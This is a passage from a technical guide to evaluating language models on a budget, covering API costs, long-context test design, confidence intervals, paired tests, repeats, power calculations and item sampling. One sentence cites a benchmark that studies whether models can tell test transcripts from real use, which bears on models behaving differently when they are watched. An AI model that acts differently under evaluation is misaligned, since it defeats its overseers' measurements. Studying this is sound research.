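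*SEAM* (Lior, Caciularu et al., 2024) left out closed models partly because of cost. It tested seven open-weight models on six datasets that require combining information from several documents. Running GPT-4 would have cost roughly $100 per dataset. The inputs were short by today's standards, averaging from about 700 to 8,200 tokens depending on the dataset, but the design called for ten rounds of up to 100 items, with three worked examples in every prompt. Lior and colleagues also left out closed models because providers may wrap prompts in hidden instructions, which would confound a study of prompt wording.

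Other studies have cut models or repeats instead of tasks:

- Hakimov and colleagues left out several EU-funded models, including EuroLLM, because of budget and run time. Each model took two to four days.
- Radau (2026), in *MRI-Eval*, tested five models on 1,365 questions about MRI scanning and ran four of them twice to see whether the answers were stable. A quota of 1,000 requests a day made a second run of Gemini 2.5 Pro impractical.
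- Subramanian dropped two models that were free but also limited to 1,000 requests a day. At 38,000 requests, each would have taken more than five weeks.

Few papers publish their total cost. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether models can tell test transcripts from real conversations, estimates that repeating its experiments would cost $4,369 at January 2026 list prices.

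That total excludes the search for good questions to ask about the transcripts, which cost another $4,642. The search can cost as much as the measurement. They try 20 questions on a fifth of the transcripts, then ask the best five (or fewer) about the rest. Each question requires sending the whole transcript again. Averaged over the whole collection, the search therefore takes $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ calls per transcript, and the measurement takes up to $0.8 \times 5 = 4$.

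### Reducing the bill

The table below starts from a larger plan to run Opus 5.5 on twelve datasets, with 50 items each, at seven lengths (8K, 16K, 32K, 64K, 96K, 128K and 512K tokens). It lists the savings in the order an evaluator should consider them and shows the effect of each on its own.

| Change | Bill |
|---|---|
| None | $2,222 |
| Half-price batches | $1,111 |
| Cached prompts, saving 30% to 40% of input costs | $1,401 to $1,606 |
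| Three lengths (8K, 128K and 512K) | $1,627 |
| 25 items per dataset | $1,111 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 in place of Opus 5.5 | $56 |
| Six datasets | $1,111 |

**Batch discounts** come first because they leave the test unchanged. The evaluator submits many requests together and accepts a delay in return for a lower price. Li and colleagues describe 50% as the standard discount. It would have cut their cost from $4,369 to $2,184, but they batched only the requests to Anthropic's models and estimate their actual cost at $2,627. Batches don't suit conversations or agent tasks, where each request depends on the last reply. The pilot should include a small batch to check that the provider accepts the same settings for batched requests.

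**Cached prompts** reduce input costs when several questions share a document. The provider stores its processing of the document and charges less for those tokens in later requests. Li and colleagues put the saving at 30% to 40% of input costs on Anthropic's models when they asked several questions about each transcript. The saving grows with the number of questions per document. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input for five questions about one document costs as much as $1 + 4 \times 0.1 = 1.4$ documents instead of five. The one-tenth price is an assumption to check against the provider's price list, along with any storage fee.

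Caching normally works only if the prompts begin with exactly the same text, so the document has to come before the question. Lior and colleagues shuffled the order of the documents in every round, which would prevent caching. Most LEAPS items have their own context, so caching would save little on them. Using the same document for several questions also makes the results less precise, because ten questions about one document provide less information than ten questions about ten documents.

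Testing **fewer lengths** is the first cut that loses information. The 512K runs account for $1,253 of the $2,222 total, while dropping 8K, 16K and 32K together saves only $206. The shortest length is also worth keeping because it shows whether the model can do the task at all. Yang and colleagues require this of a good long-context test, because otherwise a low score at 128K may have nothing to do with length.

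Removing the middle lengths hides where a model starts to fail. Yen and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B scored 97.9% on finding facts at 64K tokens but 37.8% at 128K. Someone who tested only 8K and 128K would see the drop but wouldn't know that the model was still reliable at 64K.

**Using fewer items** makes every score less certain, and the next section shows by how much. The number of items can vary by length. Running 300 items per dataset at 8K costs $259 for all twelve datasets, so an evaluator can keep 300 items at that length and use 50 at 512K. The smaller set should be a random subset of the larger one, so that results at different lengths, or from models with different budgets, can be compared on the same items.

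**A cheaper model from the same family** saves the most money. Subramanian lists Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens, one fortieth of Opus 5.5's prices. But even if Haiku's context window is long enough, its score is not an estimate of Opus's score, or even a safe lower bound. On the LEAPS tasks that require keeping track of changes, Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8 at 8K tokens and slightly better at 128K, although Sonnet is Anthropic's cheaper line. A cheap model is more useful for finding faults in the prompts and scoring before the expensive run.

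**Dropping the task** is the last resort, because it narrows what the whole comparison can show.

The evaluator should store every reply from every run, so that correcting an extraction rule never requires paying for new ones. In Mitra's example, a first run of 50,000 prompts cost $127.50. Three later changes to the scoring cost nothing with stored replies, but generating the replies again each time would have brought the total to $510. Changing the prompt, model, temperature or generation limit does require new replies.

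### Why short inputs cannot stand in for long ones

An evaluator who can't afford the long version of a task may be tempted to run a short version and assume that the ranking will hold. LEAPS gives good evidence against this. Yen and colleagues distinguish three things a model may have to do with a long input:

- In recall, the answer is a fact stated somewhere in the text.
- In state tracking, the model has to work out the answer by applying a series of changes. One dataset describes balls hidden under cups on 100 tables, lists thousands of swaps, and asks where three of the balls ended up.
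- In pattern learning, the model has to predict something new from many examples, such as a chess player's next move from that player's past games.

Recall scores changed little with length for most models, and the closed models were close to the maximum even at 512K. State tracking got steadily worse as length increased. The table shows the closed models' average state-tracking results in standard deviations above or below the mean for all 30 models at lengths from 8K to 128K.

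| Model | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

At 8K, the five models score within 0.15 of one another, and an evaluator would reasonably call them equal. At 128K, the gap between the best and the worst is 0.76. Gemini 3.5 Flash falls from a tie for second place to last, and Sonnet 5 rises from last to third. With 50 samples per dataset, the order in the middle is uncertain, but the widening gap is hard to explain by chance alone. On some state-tracking tasks at 512K, several of these models do no better than a simple guess, such as answering that nothing has changed.

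A long recall test is no substitute either. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, scored 100.0% on simple recall at 8K and 99.1% at 128K. On GraphWalks, where the model has to follow links through a large network described in text, its score fell from 75.1% to 42.7%. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap using invented biographies. At 2K tokens, nearly all their models were almost perfect on every task except one designed to be hard. The best models still averaged above 85% at finding facts in much longer inputs, but no model averaged more than 66.5% on questions that required reasoning about those facts, such as working out the age difference between two people.

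On pattern learning, a test at 8K would instead overstate the difference between GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. More examples should make prediction easier, and Terra did improve from 0.68 at 8K to 0.93 at 128K, but Sol fell from 1.59 to 1.24.

Lior and colleagues, by contrast, found no correlation between an item's length and any model's success on it. But the models they tested had context limits of 8K to 32K tokens, so their result suggests only that modest differences in length may not matter. It gives no reason to expect a ranking at 8K to hold at 128K or 512K.

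### What dropping a task does to an average

Many comparisons report a single average over all tasks, and removing the long-context ones changes what it measures. Suppose model A scores 80% on each of eight short tasks and 40% on each of four long ones, while model B scores 76% and 60%. Model B has the higher average over all twelve tasks (70.7% to 66.7%), but model A has the higher average over the short tasks alone (80% to 76%).

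| Tasks in the average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| The eight short ones | 80.0% | 76.0% |

Both scores rise when the long tasks are removed, and A overtakes B. The second average is correct for short inputs, but it becomes misleading when the evaluator keeps the benchmark's name and describes A as the better model overall. The table's title and the main claim should say that the test covered only short inputs and give the length of the longest one used.

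The distortion is worse when only some models skip a task. If B is the expensive model and the evaluator runs it only on the short tasks, the table shows 66.7% for A and 76.0% for B. Most of the 9.3-point gap comes from B's easier set of tasks.

Radau's results show how large this effect can be with real models. All five models answered the MRI questions in multiple-choice form, where GPT-5.4 scored 97.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.7%. Four of them also answered without seeing the options. This was much harder, and GPT-5.4 scored 60.3%. Radau left Gemini out of that part because its compulsory reasoning made the format of its replies unpredictable. Averaging each model's available scores would give GPT-5.4 78.7% and Gemini 94.7%, even though GPT-5.4 did significantly better on the only test both models took. Radau avoids this by reporting the two parts separately and treating the second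 as descriptive.

Evaluators should compare models only on the tasks that all of them ran. If four models ran twelve tasks and a fifth ran only eight of them, the evaluator can compare five models on eight tasks, four models on twelve, or publish both tables. Entering a zero for a missing task penalizes a model for being expensive to run, and entering the average of its other scores assumes that the missing task was no harder for it than the rest. A score from the provider's own announcement isn't a safe replacement, because the provider may have used different prompts and settings.

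Scores are also comparable only at the same input length. The main LEAPS charts show closed models at 512K and open-weight models at 128K, so they can't be used to compare the two groups. Yen and colleagues also ran both groups at the same six lengths from 8K to 128K, and those results can be compared. On state tracking at 128K, the weakest closed model scored 0.52 and the best open-weight models scored −0.20, while simple guessing scored −0.40. The open-weight models in the study had at most about 120 billion parameters, so the gap is weak evidence about the largest open-weight models available in late 2026.

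## How many prompts a comparison needs

The number of items to run depends on how small a gap between two models the test has to detect. If the models disagree on 18% of the items, 50 items can reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more. Detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,560 items.

The methods behind these figures are decades old, but many published scores still come without any measure of uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply these methods to language models. It recommends reporting a standard error and the number of questions with every score, adjusting the standard error when questions are related, comparing models question by question, and working out in advance which differences a test can detect.

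### The standard error of a score

An item scores 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right on a randomly chosen item, the average score is $p$ and the variance of one item's score is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Averaging over $n$ independent items divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error of the accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

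The evaluator doesn't know $p$, so they use the observed accuracy instead. The usual 95% interval is the accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a model that scores 70%, the interval is ±12.7 points with 50 items and ±5.2 points with 300. Halving the interval takes four times as many items.

If two models answer separate sets of items, their variances add up. With one model on 50 items and another on 300, both at about 70%, the interval on the difference is

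$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.21}{50}+\frac{0.21}{300}} \approx \pm 13.7 \text{ points}.$$

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the smaller set. Even with unlimited items for the second model, the interval would be ±12.7. An evaluator who can afford only 50 items for an expensive model, the limit the LEAPS team chose for closed models, therefore gains little from running a cheap model on more.

These formulas assume the items are a random sample from a larger population of similar questions. The interval shows how far the score might be from the model's accuracy on that population, which is usually what readers care about.

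### Comparing two models on the same items

Running both models on the same items makes the comparison more precise, because an item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Suppose models A and B answer the same 200 items:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 128 | 24 |
| **A wrong** | 12 | 36 |

A scores 76% and B scores 70%. On 164 items, the models are both right or both wrong, so those items don't favour either. A's lead comes entirely from the other 36. If $d$ is the share of items on which the models disagree (here 0.18) and $\delta$ is the difference in accuracy (0.06), the standard error of the difference is

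$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.18-0.0036}{200}} \approx 0.030.$$

This gives A a lead of 6 points, ±5.8. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and added up the two variances would get ±8.7.

In this example, an unpaired comparison would need 2.2 times as many items as a paired one for the same precision, which is typical. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated this ratio for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found a median of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39.

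A paired comparison requires each model's result on every item, which many publications leave out. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the paired standard error is close to the standard error of one model's score. Readers who have only the scores can therefore use one model's standard error as a rough estimate of the paired one. In the example, A's standard error and the paired standard error are both 3.0 points. By this rule, if two models score about 70% on the same 300 items, a gap smaller than about 5 points could easily be chance. Wang tested the rule only on right-or-wrong scores and found some exceptions.

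### Intervals and tests for small samples

The paired interval runs from 0.2 to 11.8 points, which excludes zero, so A's lead looks statistically significant. But the exact McNemar test, which uses only the items on which the models disagree, gives a p-value of about 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12 if the models were equally good and each of the 36 disagreements was therefore as likely to favour B as A.

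The interval gave a more favourable result because it relies on the normal approximation, which replaces the distribution of coin tosses with a smooth bell curve. With only 36 disagreements, the two differ enough to change the conclusion.

The exact test, by contrast, is too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the split that occurred. It gives a p-value of 0.047 here. If we start by assuming that every possible share of disagreements in A's favour is equally likely, a simple Bayesian calculation gives a 97.6% probability that A is better. The evidence for A is fairly strong but borderline by the usual standard. An evaluator should choose the test before seeing the results and report the p-value, not just whether it fell below 0.05.

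The normal approximation also fails for single scores when the evaluation is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the questions, were also too narrow.

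For a single accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed accuracy and $z$ is 1.96 for 95%. The difference is largest near 0% and 100%:

| Right answers | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
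|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 | 57.3% to 82.7% | 56.2% to 80.9% |
| 48 of 50 | 90.6% to 101.4% | 86.5% to 98.9% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |

The normal interval for 48 right answers includes impossible scores, and the one for 20 out of 20 implies that the model could never make a mistake. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates both the Wilson interval and the exact test:

```python
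from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(48, 50).proportion_ci(method="wilson")  # 0.865 to 0.989
binomtest(24, 36).pvalue                          # 0.065
```

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for estimating the size of a paired difference on a small set of items. The method allows for the correlation between the models, and they provide code for it. They deliberately don't say how many items are enough to make the normal approximation safe. Since the better methods take almost no compute, an evaluator can use them on a set of any size.

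On very small sets, the exact test cannot reach significance unless the gap is large. Five disagreements that all favour the same model give a p-value of 0.0625, and six give 0.031. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies this to a comparison on 60 tasks, where six such disagreements make a gap of 10 percentage points. A change that truly fixed 5% of the tasks and broke none would have reached significance 7.9% of the time, and detecting it reliably would have taken 157 tasks.

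### New items or more repeats

An evaluator with money for 200 calls can run 200 items once or 50 items four times. The choice depends on where the variation in the scores comes from. Some items are harder than others, and a model may also answer the same item correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. With $n$ items and $K$ repeats,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_b + V_w/K}{n}},$$

where $V_b$ is the variance between items in the model's probability of answering correctly, and $V_w$ is the average variance within an item. Repeats reduce only the second part. A model with 70% accuracy might have $V_b = 0.10$ and $V_w = 0.11$, which add up to $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$.

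| Items × repeats | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1 | 50 | 6.5 points |
| 50 × 4 | 200 | 5.0 points |
| 50 × unlimited | – | 4.5 points |
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 3.2 points |

New items are a better use of the budget than repeats, as long as they cost no more. For a fixed total of $N = nK$ calls, the variance is $(K V_b + V_w)/N$, which is lowest when $K = 1$.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much results varied between problems and between repeated runs of the same problem. They tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, with five runs per problem. On average, 80% of the problems passed every time or failed every time, so repeats had little variation to remove. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. They set the temperature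 to 0.3 where they could. A higher temperature or more problems of medium difficulty would probably make repeats more useful.

Treating repeats as extra items is a serious mistake. An evaluator who counted 50 items × 4 repeats as 200 independent answers would report a standard error of 3.2 points instead of 5.0. The correct method is to average the repeats for each item and calculate the standard error from the 50 averages. Zhou and colleagues give three widths for GPT-4.1's 95% interval, measured from end to end:

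- 8.6 points if all 495 runs count as independent;
- 18.2 points for its accuracy on new problems of the same kind;
- 4.1 points for its accuracy on these 99 problems alone.

The first figure is wrong for either purpose.

#### When repeats are worth buying

Repeats make sense when the benchmark has no more items, or when new ones are expensive. If each new item adds a cost $c_p$ on top of $c_g$ per generation, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of repeats is

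$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_w\,c_p}{V_b\,c_g}}.$$

This can apply to long documents with cached prompts. In the earlier cost estimate, a 512,000-token item cost $2.09 with Claude Opus 5.5, and another reply to the same prompt costs about $0.24 with the cache discount assumed there. With the variances above, the formula then gives 2.9 repeats. For about $104, an evaluator could run 50 items once, with a standard error of 6.5 points, or 40 items three times, with a standard error of 5.8 points.

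Repeats also help more in a paired comparison. Pairing cancels much of the variation in difficulty, because both models are tested on the same items, but it doesn't cancel the randomness in each model's replies. Wang found that this randomness usually makes up most of the remaining variation. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant in a paired test with one reply per problem. Averaging many replies per problem lowers that to between 2 and 4 points.

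New items, if available, are still better than repeats of old ones. In an example of Miller's with 198 items, running each item ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from about 13 points to 7.5. Using the same 1,980 calls per model on new items would reduce it to 4.2.

Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for repeats. Miller imagines true-or-false questions on which a model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, two thirds of the variance is within items, so repeats can remove it. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer. The total variance is the same, but all of it is between items, where repeats can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score.

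If an API returns logprobs for a one-token answer, the evaluator can score each item by the probability of the correct answer, which removes the within-item variance with a single call per item. If the API returns only text, the evaluator has to sample each item repeatedly to reduce that variance.

### How much scores change between runs

Several recent studies have run the same model on the same items more than once. The variation between runs depends heavily on the size of the benchmark and the kind of task. The report on *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic-focused model family, gives results from three runs of each benchmark. Almost 90% of these results varied by less than 1 point. The most variable benchmark, which had only 100 questions, had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs.

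Agents, which take many steps to complete a task, tend to vary more because a small early difference can change the steps that follow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from one run of each system may therefore be noise.

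A model's total score can stay nearly the same between runs even when many of its results change. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, a model attempted the same 980 tasks twice at temperature 0, and 113 of them (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. If those changes were independent and equally likely in either direction, the two totals would typically differ by only about 1 percentage point. Scores on small subsets are much less stable. For example, another model's pass rate on a single project fell from 60% to 25%.

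The largest variation is in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which examined a 95-task test of tool use. Scores in 23 runs of the same set-up ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each task had passed or failed independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 4.7 points. Something may therefore have shifted the results of many tasks at once, though 23 runs are too few to be sure. One possible cause is the AI judge, which wrote new marking criteria for every run.

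Differences between runs are only part of the uncertainty. In the Confidence Bench comparison, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 200 questions three times and drew error bars from the standard deviation across runs. Those bars don't show how much the scores would change with 200 different questions, and they would be zero for any model that gave the same answers in every run.

Run totals are also an inefficient way to measure randomness. In Wang's example, a model answers 100 questions in each of five runs and gets each question right half the time. Estimating the within-item variance from the five totals gives an estimate with about 500 times the variance of one made by calculating it for each question and averaging. Two or three repeats of each item in a pilot are therefore enough for a rough estimate of $V_w$, provided the evaluator keeps the results for every item.

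### Several questions about one document

The standard error formula assumes that items are independent, but a model that misreads a document may get several questions about it wrong. If every document has $m$ questions, the variance increases by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results on two questions about the same document. It is 0 if the questions are unrelated and 1 if a model always gets all of them right or all of them wrong.

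With 300 questions about 30 documents and $\rho = 0.2$, the factor is $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$, so the 300 questions are worth about 107 independent ones. The interval at 70% accuracy grows from ±5.2 to ±8.7 points. Even an unlimited number of questions about these 30 documents would be worth no more than $30/0.2 = 150$ independent ones.

Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models:

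| Benchmark | Questions that belong together | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One mathematics question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The clustered standard error is calculated from the results, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess $\rho$. But this estimate becomes unreliable with few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many problems from each mathematics template by changing names and numbers. A template here means the problem that the variants share, not the prompt wording.

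One small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. A bootstrap that resampled whole templates raised this to 85%, still below the intended 95%.

Qiu's solution is to estimate $\rho$ from other data and widen the ordinary interval by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. When success was measured from one reply per problem, this brought coverage to between 93% and 98% in the clustered designs. The estimate can come from earlier models' results on the same benchmark or from a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. It has to come from a similar benchmark because $\rho$ varies widely, from about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic to only 0.037 for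 tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified.

For a paired comparison, the relevant $\rho$ is the correlation between the *differences* in the models' results. This may be smaller than the correlation between one model's results, because a document that is equally hard for both models lowers both scores without changing the difference.

### Turning a budget into a detectable gap

Before paying for a run, the evaluator should work out how large a gap it could detect. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that if the gap is real, the test will find it significant 80% of the time. For significance, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Combining this with the paired standard error gives

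$$n = \frac{7.85\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2},$$

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. If two models disagree on 18% of items, detecting a 3-point gap takes

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.18-0.0009)}{0.0009} \approx 1{,}560 \text{ items}.$$

If each document has ten questions and $\rho$ is 0.2 for the differences, this rises to about 4,370.

The disagreement rate matters as much as the number of items. If the models disagreed on 5% of items, about 430 items would be enough for the same 3-point gap. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), some pairs of set-ups disagreed on 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions. A 3.0-point effect in those pairs was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point effect in pairs that disagreed more often.

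A pilot can estimate $d$, but not precisely. If 18 of 100 pilot items show a disagreement, the true rate could plausibly be 25%, and the 3-point gap would then need about 2,170 items. Without a pilot, one can use Wang's rule and estimate $d$ as $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 for models near 70%.

When the budget is fixed, the evaluator can solve the same formula for the gap:

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{7.85\,d}{n+7.85}}.$$

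The table applies it to the Opus 5.5 costs from the previous section, about 4 cents for a short item and $2.09 for one with 512,000 tokens. The table assumes independent items, one reply per item and 18% disagreement.

| Budget per model | Short items | Detectable gap | 512K items | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2,403 | 2.4 points | 47 | 16.0 points |
| $400 | 9,615 | 1.2 points | 191 | 8.4 points |
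| $1,600 | 38,461 | 0.6 points | 766 | 4.3 points |

Detecting a gap half as large costs four times as much. For short tasks, the evaluator will often use every item in the benchmark before spending the whole budget. For long tasks, an evaluator with $100 per model should expect to detect only large differences between models. Pooling several long-context datasets gives more statistical power than testing each one separately, but it measures only the average difference across them.

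A significant result can also mislead if the run is too small. Suppose the true gap between two models is 3 points, and they disagree on 9 of 50 items. The exact test gives a significant result only if one model wins at least 8 of the 9, which means a lead of at least 14 points. Any significant result would therefore overstate the true gap more than fourfold.

### Ranking many models

A table of nine models gives 36 pairwise comparisons. If all the models were equally good and the tests were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one comparison reached $p < 0.05$ by luck. Evaluators correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they make more comparisons. Holm's method sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match.

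Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied this to a table of nine models' MMLU scores from Meta's Llama 3 report. evalci is a free Python library that calculates intervals, paired tests and corrections from a file of item-level results. Although MMLU has 14,042 questions, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction:

| Higher model | Lower model | Gap | Adjusted p |
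|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 points | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 points | 0.065 |

This doesn't show that the models in each pair were equally good. By the ordinary formula, each gap has an uncorrected p-value between about 0.02 and 0.03, so all three would have been significant without the correction. Chandrahas also had to use an unpaired test, because the item-level results were not public, and notes that a paired test would probably find more gaps significant. If pairing improved precision as much here as it did for the median of the 40 leaderboard pairs, all three gaps would be significant even after correction.

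With fewer items, rankings are much less certain. On their 99 programming problems, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 pairs with neighbouring ranks at the 95% level, even with a paired method and five runs. For nearly every model, the plausible ranks covered two to four positions. An evaluator can publish this range beside each model's score instead of a single rank.

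The simplest way to reduce the penalty is to plan fewer comparisons. Someone deciding whether to replace a current model with one of eight alternatives needs only eight comparisons instead of the 36 possible among all nine models. Subramanian defined groups of comparisons in advance and applied Holm's method within each group. If an evaluator needs all 36 comparisons, detecting a 3-point gap at the strictest threshold takes about 3,250 items instead of 1,560.

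A non-significant gap is not evidence that two models are tied. Subramanian describes five decision models as statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but the observed differences ranged from −6.6 to +4.3 points. To claim that two models are equivalent, an evaluator should decide how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin.

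### What an interval leaves out

Confidence intervals cover chance variation, not systematic error. If an extraction rule misses 5% of a model's right answers, running more items only narrows the interval around the wrong score. At 10,000 items and 70% accuracy, the interval is ±0.9 points and will almost certainly exclude the true accuracy.

How an evaluator selects items can cause the same problem. Qiu simulated drawing 40 SWE-bench tasks from a few repositories chosen at random with equal probability. The average score was 3 to 4 points lower than on the full benchmark because large repositories received too little weight.

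The interval also doesn't account for contamination. If a model has seen the questions in training, its score can be precise and still far above its accuracy on new questions. Zhou and colleagues chose the newest problems to limit this risk, but they didn't test for contamination and don't claim to have ruled it out.

Comparing two models on the same items cancels an error only if the error affects both scores equally. An incorrect answer key may lower both scores by about the same amount. But the difference between the scores changes if a token limit cuts off only one model's replies, or if only one model was trained on the test.

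The interval also applies only to questions like those in the benchmark, asked with the same prompt wording. A company that wants a model to answer customers' billing questions may learn more from 200 of its own past enquiries than from 14,042 exam questions, even though the interval from 200 enquiries will be about eight times as wide.

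## Choosing test items and prompt wordings on a fixed budget

An evaluator who can afford 300 calls on a benchmark of 14,000 items has to decide which 300 items to run and how to word the prompt. A random subset is the best default. Some methods estimate the full benchmark score as accurately with fewer items, but most of them rely on older models' results and do worse than random sampling when the new model is much stronger than those models. Splitting the same 300 calls across several prompt templates is better than using one template.

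### Drawing a random subset

The evaluator should draw the subset once, before testing any model, publish the item numbers and use the same items for every model. This takes a few lines of Python:

```python
import random
order = sorted(item_ids)
random.Random(2026).shuffle(order)
subset = order[:300]
```

Keeping the whole shuffled list makes it easy to vary the budget, because the first 50 items are a random subset of the first 300. The evaluator should not try several seeds and keep the one whose results they like best.

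The first 300 items of the original file are not a random sample, because benchmark files are usually sorted in some way. MMLU's files are in alphabetical order by subject, so the first 100 test questions are all about abstract algebra. Other files group items by source document or difficulty. Evaluation software often lets users limit the number of items, but this setting may take them from the top of the file.

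The standard errors in the previous section describe accuracy on new questions of the same kind. If the evaluator only wants to know the score on the full benchmark, the error is smaller. For $k$ items out of $N$, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, use the standard sampling formula

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}.$$

At 70% accuracy, the finite population correction lowers the standard error from 2.6 to 2.2 points for a sample of 300 items out of 1,000, but it makes almost no difference for 300 out of MMLU's 14,042.

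Ling and colleagues found that most random subsets give small errors but a few give much larger ones. The same items tend to be easy for different models, so an easy subset raises all their scores, and testing more models on it doesn't average out the error. This matters less for paired comparisons, because a shift shared by both models cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

### Stratified sampling

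Stratified sampling divides the benchmark into groups, such as subjects or difficulty levels, and draws a random sample from each in proportion to its size. This prevents an unusually easy or hard mix. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% and 50% of them right. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so the variance per item in a simple random sample is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. With stratified sampling, only the variance within the groups counts:

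$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{2} = 0.17.$$

With 200 items, the standard error falls from 3.2 to 2.9 points, as if the evaluator had run 247 items.

The gain from stratification depends on how much accuracy differs between groups. If the model scored 75% on one group and 65% on the other, the variance would fall only to 0.2075. Grouping by difficulty therefore usually helps more than grouping by subject. In a paired comparison, stratification helps only if the gap between the two models differs from group to group.

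Evaluators can estimate an item's difficulty from the share of earlier models that got it right. If those estimates are wrong for a new model, the gain shrinks but the score stays unbiased, because the evaluator still draws items at random within each group.

Another version takes the same number of items from every subject, so each subject's score must be weighted by its share of the full benchmark. Suppose a model scores 80% on a subject with 900 items and 40% on one with 100. Its score on the full benchmark is 76%, but a plain average over equal samples gives 60%. Weighting the two scores by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 76%.

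### Choosing items from older models' results

If earlier models nearly always got two items both right or both wrong, testing a new model on both adds little information. *Anchor Points* (2023) therefore groups items on which earlier models behaved alike, runs the new model on one representative of each group, and weights each result by its group's size. With 1 to 30 representatives, this method ranked 87 combinations of models and prompts better than random selection did.

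Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, reported that 100 chosen items were enough to estimate accuracy on all of MMLU. Their method uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model $i$ gets item $j$ right is

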